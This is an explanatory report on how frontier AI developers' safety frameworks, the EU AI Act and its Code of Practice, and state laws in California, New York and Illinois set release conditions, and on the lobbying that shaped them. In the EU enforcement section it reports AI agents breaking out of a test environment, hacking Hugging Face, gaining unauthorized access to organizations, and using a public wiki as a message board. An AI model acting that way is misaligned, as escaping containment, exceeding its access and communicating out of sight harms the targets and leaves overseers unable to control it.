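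| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The model helps people with low or medium resources to cause additional severe harm, compared with having no generative AI | Cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |

OpenAI calls its threshold in the table "High", and a model that reaches it needs adequate safeguards before release. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

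The choice of comparison affects how strict a threshold is. If testers compare a new model with those already on the market, each company can point to its rivals' products and conclude that its own adds little danger. The whole industry could then become more dangerous without anyone crossing a threshold. OpenAI avoids this in its weapons threshold by comparing new models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind does so by comparing them with a world without generative AI. But none of the three thresholds uses numbers to define words like "significantly" or "meaningful", so the company still has a lot of room for judgment.

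The release conditions also differ in what happens when a model fails them. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

### What the companies loosened and tightened

A company has to persuade legislators to get an easier test written into law, but it can make the test in its own framework easier just by editing the document. All three companies have edited their frameworks since the start of 2025, with some changes loosening the rules and others tightening them.

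OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of capabilities that could hold up a release. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and other means. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

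In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back a model whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy, version 3.0, also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

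Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and it also supports release conditions set by law, since a law would bind its competitors too. But it means the company with the best-known promise to stop now makes that promise only conditionally. OpenAI's clause about rivals has a similar effect, because a reckless competitor can give a more careful company a reason to lower its standard.

### Have the companies kept their promises?

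*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

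A zero in this study means that a company had not publicly shown that it kept the promise. The company may have had good security that it did not describe, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, but the public cannot tell such a company from one that did nothing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the texts of the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the AI developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

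The low scores partly reflect a hard test, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to the field being young.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
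|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries already use. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the part of a framework closest to a passing standard.

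Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so the scores don't show how closely a company follows its own. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Outsiders will rarely be able to show that a company broke a commitment worded this way. This matters more now that the frameworks have a place in law and regulators in the European Union and California use them to hold developers to account.

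## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union has written many of these voluntary practices into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and reduce their risks. A developer does not need permission to release a model in Europe, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can have it restricted or withdrawn afterwards.

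### What the Act requires

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models and revise the threshold as the technology changes. The law firm Freshfields explains that a developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities.

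Developers must notify the Commission of these models, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the notification does not start a review that the model has to pass. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists what the developer must do:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the red-teaming.
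2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty requires much more than testing. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", so a developer that only ran a few hacking tests would not comply with the article. But the article sets no passing score, does not list the dangers to test for, and does not require testing by anyone outside the company.

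Only the AI Office can enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers, backed by fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to do so |
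| 93 | Request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" even for a recall, but a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases without a finding that they broke the law.

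The Act therefore lets the Commission halt a model but does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing one. The Commission could not use this power for the first year. The duties applied from August 2, 2025, but Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines came only a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

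### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated uses of AI. A system for a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, would have to meet a list of requirements before it went on the market. In 2022 legislators considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too. This was the closest the Act came to setting a condition for releasing such models, although developers would have checked their own compliance in most cases.

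OpenAI opposed the idea. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the official record notes their concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with several requests:

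- GPT-3, its main language model at the time, should not count as high-risk "by itself", because the risk depended on how a customer used it.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.
- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a potentially long assessment by officials first.
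- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high-risk.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties, including risk assessments. An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions also appeared after OpenAI sent its paper. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

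OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the overview and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the warning within days.

This is better evidence of influence than most, because the requests are in writing and the text changed to match several of them. It still doesn't establish what caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had been asking for similar changes, so OpenAI's contribution may have been small. Legislators also had their own reason to create a separate category, since a model that can draft both poems and job rejections fits badly into a law organized by use. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Parliament also added duties for foundation models that were not among the white paper's requests.

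### France, Germany and Italy

The Parliament's version then went into negotiations with the member governments. In November 2023, a few weeks before the negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a standard description of each model, with no penalties at first. They reasoned that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications. Ministers also worried that binding rules would make it harder for Europe's few developers to compete with American ones.

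Mistral, the French developer founded that spring, made the same case in public. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted rules for products rather than for the models they are built on. Cédric O, the former minister advising Mistral, also spoke out against strict rules for foundation models. The German developer Aleph Alpha had similar objections.

France's position matched Mistral's argument, which suggests that the company may have influenced the government, particularly given O's contacts there. But a French government that wanted a national champion in AI would have had reason to protect Mistral even without lobbying.

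The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The deal of December 2023 created binding duties, backed by fines, for models above 10²⁵ operations. Smaller models got lighter rules, and the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The deal also kept the codes as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed some members of the Parliament because the case for sparing Mistral had rested on Europe's independence from American technology companies.

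### Drafting the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves much open, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers more detail. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and those that don't follow it must show the Commission another adequate method. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025.

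The lobbying extended to the Code. In early 2025 Meta sent a confidential paper complaining of "regulatory overreach" in the second draft, which it considered a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, made the paper public. The two groups concluded that big technology companies had succeeded in weakening the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes their finding that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on". For example, companies that develop models could attend special workshops with the experts leading the work.

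Some of this access has an innocent explanation in the Act itself, which lets the AI Office invite developers to help write a code but gives civil society groups only a supporting role. In its account of the process, the Commission emphasized the independence of the 13 experts and the contributions of more than 1,000 participants, including academics and civil society groups. This answers the charge that only industry had a say, but industry could still have had better access than the others. The two campaign groups also alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting. In June 2025 they took this complaint to the European Ombudswoman and claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to it, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

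### What changed between the drafts

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, every signatory had to assess only four risks, and discrimination had moved to a second, optional list. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights voluntary.

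| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Other risks, such as discrimination | On a list for optional consideration | The developer must consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for its model |
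| Outside testing before release | An independent risk assessment, including model evaluations, with exceptions | Independent model evaluations, with exceptions |

The final Code restored some of what the third draft had removed. A developer must now follow a process to identify risks beyond the four that the Code always requires it to address. But the developer also judges the result, and it may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. The Commission seems to expect more. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those four among the risks that developers must address, but does not mention jobs or markets.

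The final Code gives outside evaluators a narrower role than the third draft did. The draft's independent risk assessment would have let outsiders question the company's whole argument that a model was safe enough. Under the final Code, they evaluate the model and the company does the rest of the assessment. A company may also skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

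The Code allows a signatory to release a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory also defines "acceptable", as it would in its own safety framework. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, though in some circumstances the Code allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days later.

Lobbying may have weakened the Code. Meta complained about the second draft, and the third had a shorter list of mandatory risks, which fits the campaigners' account. But the drafters had other reasons to cut the list. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge were further along than tests for society-wide discrimination. The drafters also knew that the Code would be of little use unless the main developers signed it. Because signing was voluntary, unlike compliance with the AI Act, the companies had leverage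 that could have softened the text even without lobbying.

### Who signed

Christoph notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Microsoft signed it too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation, singling out the copyright rules, so safety testing was evidently not its main obstacle to signing the full Code.

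Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal suggests that Meta didn't get the Code it wanted, though the text could still have changed in its favor. Article 55 of the Act applies to Meta even though it didn't sign. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information.

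### The simplification package

A week before the final Code came out, more than 40 European executives, including Mensch, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years, including the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

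Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and other support for companies. The package did not change the frontier rules. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no amendments to Articles 51, 53 or 93, and the AI Office began to enforce the developers' duties on schedule. The office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model.

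The executives therefore got a delay for only half of what they requested. The delayed half includes the Act's nearest equivalent to an impact assessment, a duty for certain organizations that use high-risk systems to study the effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty applies only from December 2027. The Act's narrower requirements for frontier models took effect first.

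### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

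By then the office had a more urgent problem, a series of security incidents involving AI agents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*, a testing partner had given Claude real internet access by mistake. In September OpenAI confirmed another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

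On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed its report on the Graz incident, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The law requires such reports without undue delay. Cornelißen also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month.

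*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office sent further questions in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

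Virkkunen also said that the AI Act requires testing by outside experts for very capable models. Article 55 does not mention outside experts. The requirement is in the Code, with the two exceptions, so it is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company like Meta for relying only on its own testers.

Both companies' replies arrived on November 24. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers. It had not fined either company or restricted a model. This pace is not unusual, as Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases against large online platforms soon after it gained powers over them in 2023, and none led to a fine in the first year.

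Staffing limits how closely the AI Office can check what developers report. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to move from asking questions to using evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

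The incidents also exposed a dispute about when the law starts to apply. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover a hack during an internal test. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do so. If the exemption prevails, the EU's rules would not cover the period before release, when these models did their damage.

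## California and New York: from release bans to disclosure laws

California and New York each came close to banning the release of dangerous frontier models. California's legislature passed a ban in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in June 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal. Both states now have laws that require large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they find, but the developers still decide whether to release a model.

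### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version relied on a "positive safety determination", which Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a developer's reasonable belief that its model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one, even allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A new state body would have overseen the developers (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

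The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill was about "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. A last category took in other harms of comparable severity. Discrimination and job losses were outside the definition. A developer would have had these duties:

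1. Before training, protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure.
2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
3. Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
4. Hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban also applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and complying with the law.
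5. Within 30 days of release, send the state attorney general a signed statement that included the outcome of the assessment.
6. From 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with all of this.
7. Report safety incidents within 72 hours.

No official would have examined a model before its release. The developer would have run the tests and judged whether the risk was unreasonable, a word the bill did not define. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release, but would often have learned the test results only after the release. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a weak protocol would have been easier to defend if the whole industry's protocols were weak.

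The attorney general could seek fines from a developer only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

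### What Anthropic asked for

The limit on fines was new in August 2024, and Anthropic had asked for something close to it. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research", so the state could easily require the wrong thing. As an example, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities.

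Anthropic wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol and be truthful about it, but to let them decide what it contained. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the amended bill.

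| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still enforce the whole bill by injunction |
| Count the quality of the protocol when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Added |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main duties |
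| Stop requiring a full list of tests before training begins | Developers would record the tests before release instead |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

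This is unusually good evidence of a company's influence. Anthropic made its requests in writing three weeks before the text changed, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took account of the company's concerns. Others also asked for changes, however. Calvin credits conversations with academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and attributes the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from startups and larger companies.

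The amendments left the release ban in place. Whether they harmed the public depends on whether the science was developed enough for officials to write decent standards. Anthropic improved the bill if the standards would have been bad, but if they would have been decent, the company helped to remove fines that could have deterred a reckless release.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and its own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred.

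### The veto

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. Some Democrats in Washington also opposed the bill. A letter of August 19, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), said that the amendments had improved the bill but that its underlying structure still had substantial problems.

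The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it ignored how people used a model, and so would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and noted that methods of reducing catastrophic risk were changing quickly. But Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and also rejected OpenAI's main argument by writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

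Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that former House speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for letting small entrepreneurs and academics dominate, rather than "big tech". This is an odd description of the veto, because several of the biggest technology companies had wanted it and the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million. Pelosi may have been thinking of people who build on large open models, which developers might have stopped releasing if the bill had become law.

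Newsom's objection to the threshold is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties to fewer companies. He may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable when the duties were light, in which case his real objection was to the strictness of the duties. Newsom opened the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's success in mind, though a governor can care about that without being lobbied.

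### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

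AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, has two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million:

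- Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, uses outside assessors, and takes the results into account when deciding on a release.
- By the day of release, publish a transparency report that summarizes the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.
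- Regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.
- Give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

The law also protects these employees from retaliation at every covered developer. "Catastrophic risk" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from human control.

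SB 53 does not specify any tests or set a passing standard. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. SB 1047 would have barred the release if that risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of the finding and may then release the model.

The one exception is that a company commits an offense if it breaks a promise in its own framework to hold such a model back, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise to hold back models. The fine is also small, at most 1% of the $100 million in computing costs above which SB 1047 would have applied.

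Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. The law includes several changes that Anthropic requested in 2024 and Wiener refused. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, cloud companies don't have to identify customers, and there is no catch-all category of harm. But SB 53 left out the other half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, liability after a catastrophe, which was supposed to balance the lighter rules.

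The bill's resemblance to what the companies were already doing could come from lobbying or from the working group reaching similar conclusions. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field, which also explains the resemblance.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version it passed barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage (New York State Senate, 2025). Developers also had to write a safety protocol, describe their tests in detail and keep records that would let others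 repeat them.

The bill measured a developer's size by its spending on computing, not its revenue, so it could cover a well-funded startup with no customers. It also covered some cheaper models that a company had trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

New York's governor can demand changes to a bill after it passes. In early December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word, two people who had seen the proposal told Issie Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Hochul signed the version passed in June later that month, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027.

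The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement. The sponsors won back some of what Hochul's draft would have removed. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, not 15 days, and the fine for a repeat violation is three times California's. New York's frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules.

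| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Computing for one model above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Total computing for frontier models above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
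| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Lets the attorney general seek an injunction | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The amended act contains one condition for release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This is a little like a license, except that it does not depend on safety results. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

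### Who asked for the changes in New York

The trade group Tech:NYC had asked for nearly this outcome. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State (2025) that New York should align its rules with California's, which would in effect create a national standard. The sponsors instead wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could build on. After Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment and thanked her.

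Other groups opposed the bill outright. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied the legislature against it without success and then turned to Hochul. The Chamber of Progress wrote to the governor that the bill lacked a clear rationale or a concrete public benefit, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like RAISE. Lapowsky put the American Innovators Network's spending against AI regulation in New York that year at more than $300,000. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the network.

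David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000. The super PAC Leading the Future had begun advertising against Bores that week, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that it had "scared" the governor, but called this a gut reaction.

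Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite, Fox News reported. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, denied that donations had any effect and told Lapowsky that the governor judged bills on their merits. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

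Hochul's objection to the ban had some merit, because the June text never explained when a risk becomes unreasonable. But the replacement lets each company write its own safety standard instead of setting a more specific one. The ban's vagueness also doesn't explain why she wanted to cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%, or to drop the distilled-model rule, which had a precise dollar threshold.

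The case for industry influence also has a weak point. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first draft went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If so, Hochul wasn't simply following the trade group's instructions. She may have wanted a uniform rule for its own sake, or one that a federal government hostile to state AI laws would be more likely to leave alone.

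### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. State lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

Illinois modeled much of its law on California's and New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Unlike either, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins, the audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

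SB 1047 would have required auditors to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, which is close to judging whether the model is safe. Under a disclosure law, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass even if its model is unsafe. The audit can still catch a company that claims to have run tests it never ran.

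### The laws in practice

There is still little evidence on how these laws work. California's is the only one of the three in force, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead author, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later and possibly stricter rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions and then checks what they report. Singer and colleagues think the result depends on decisions California is only beginning to make, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports. They conclude that the state needs stronger evaluators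 and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

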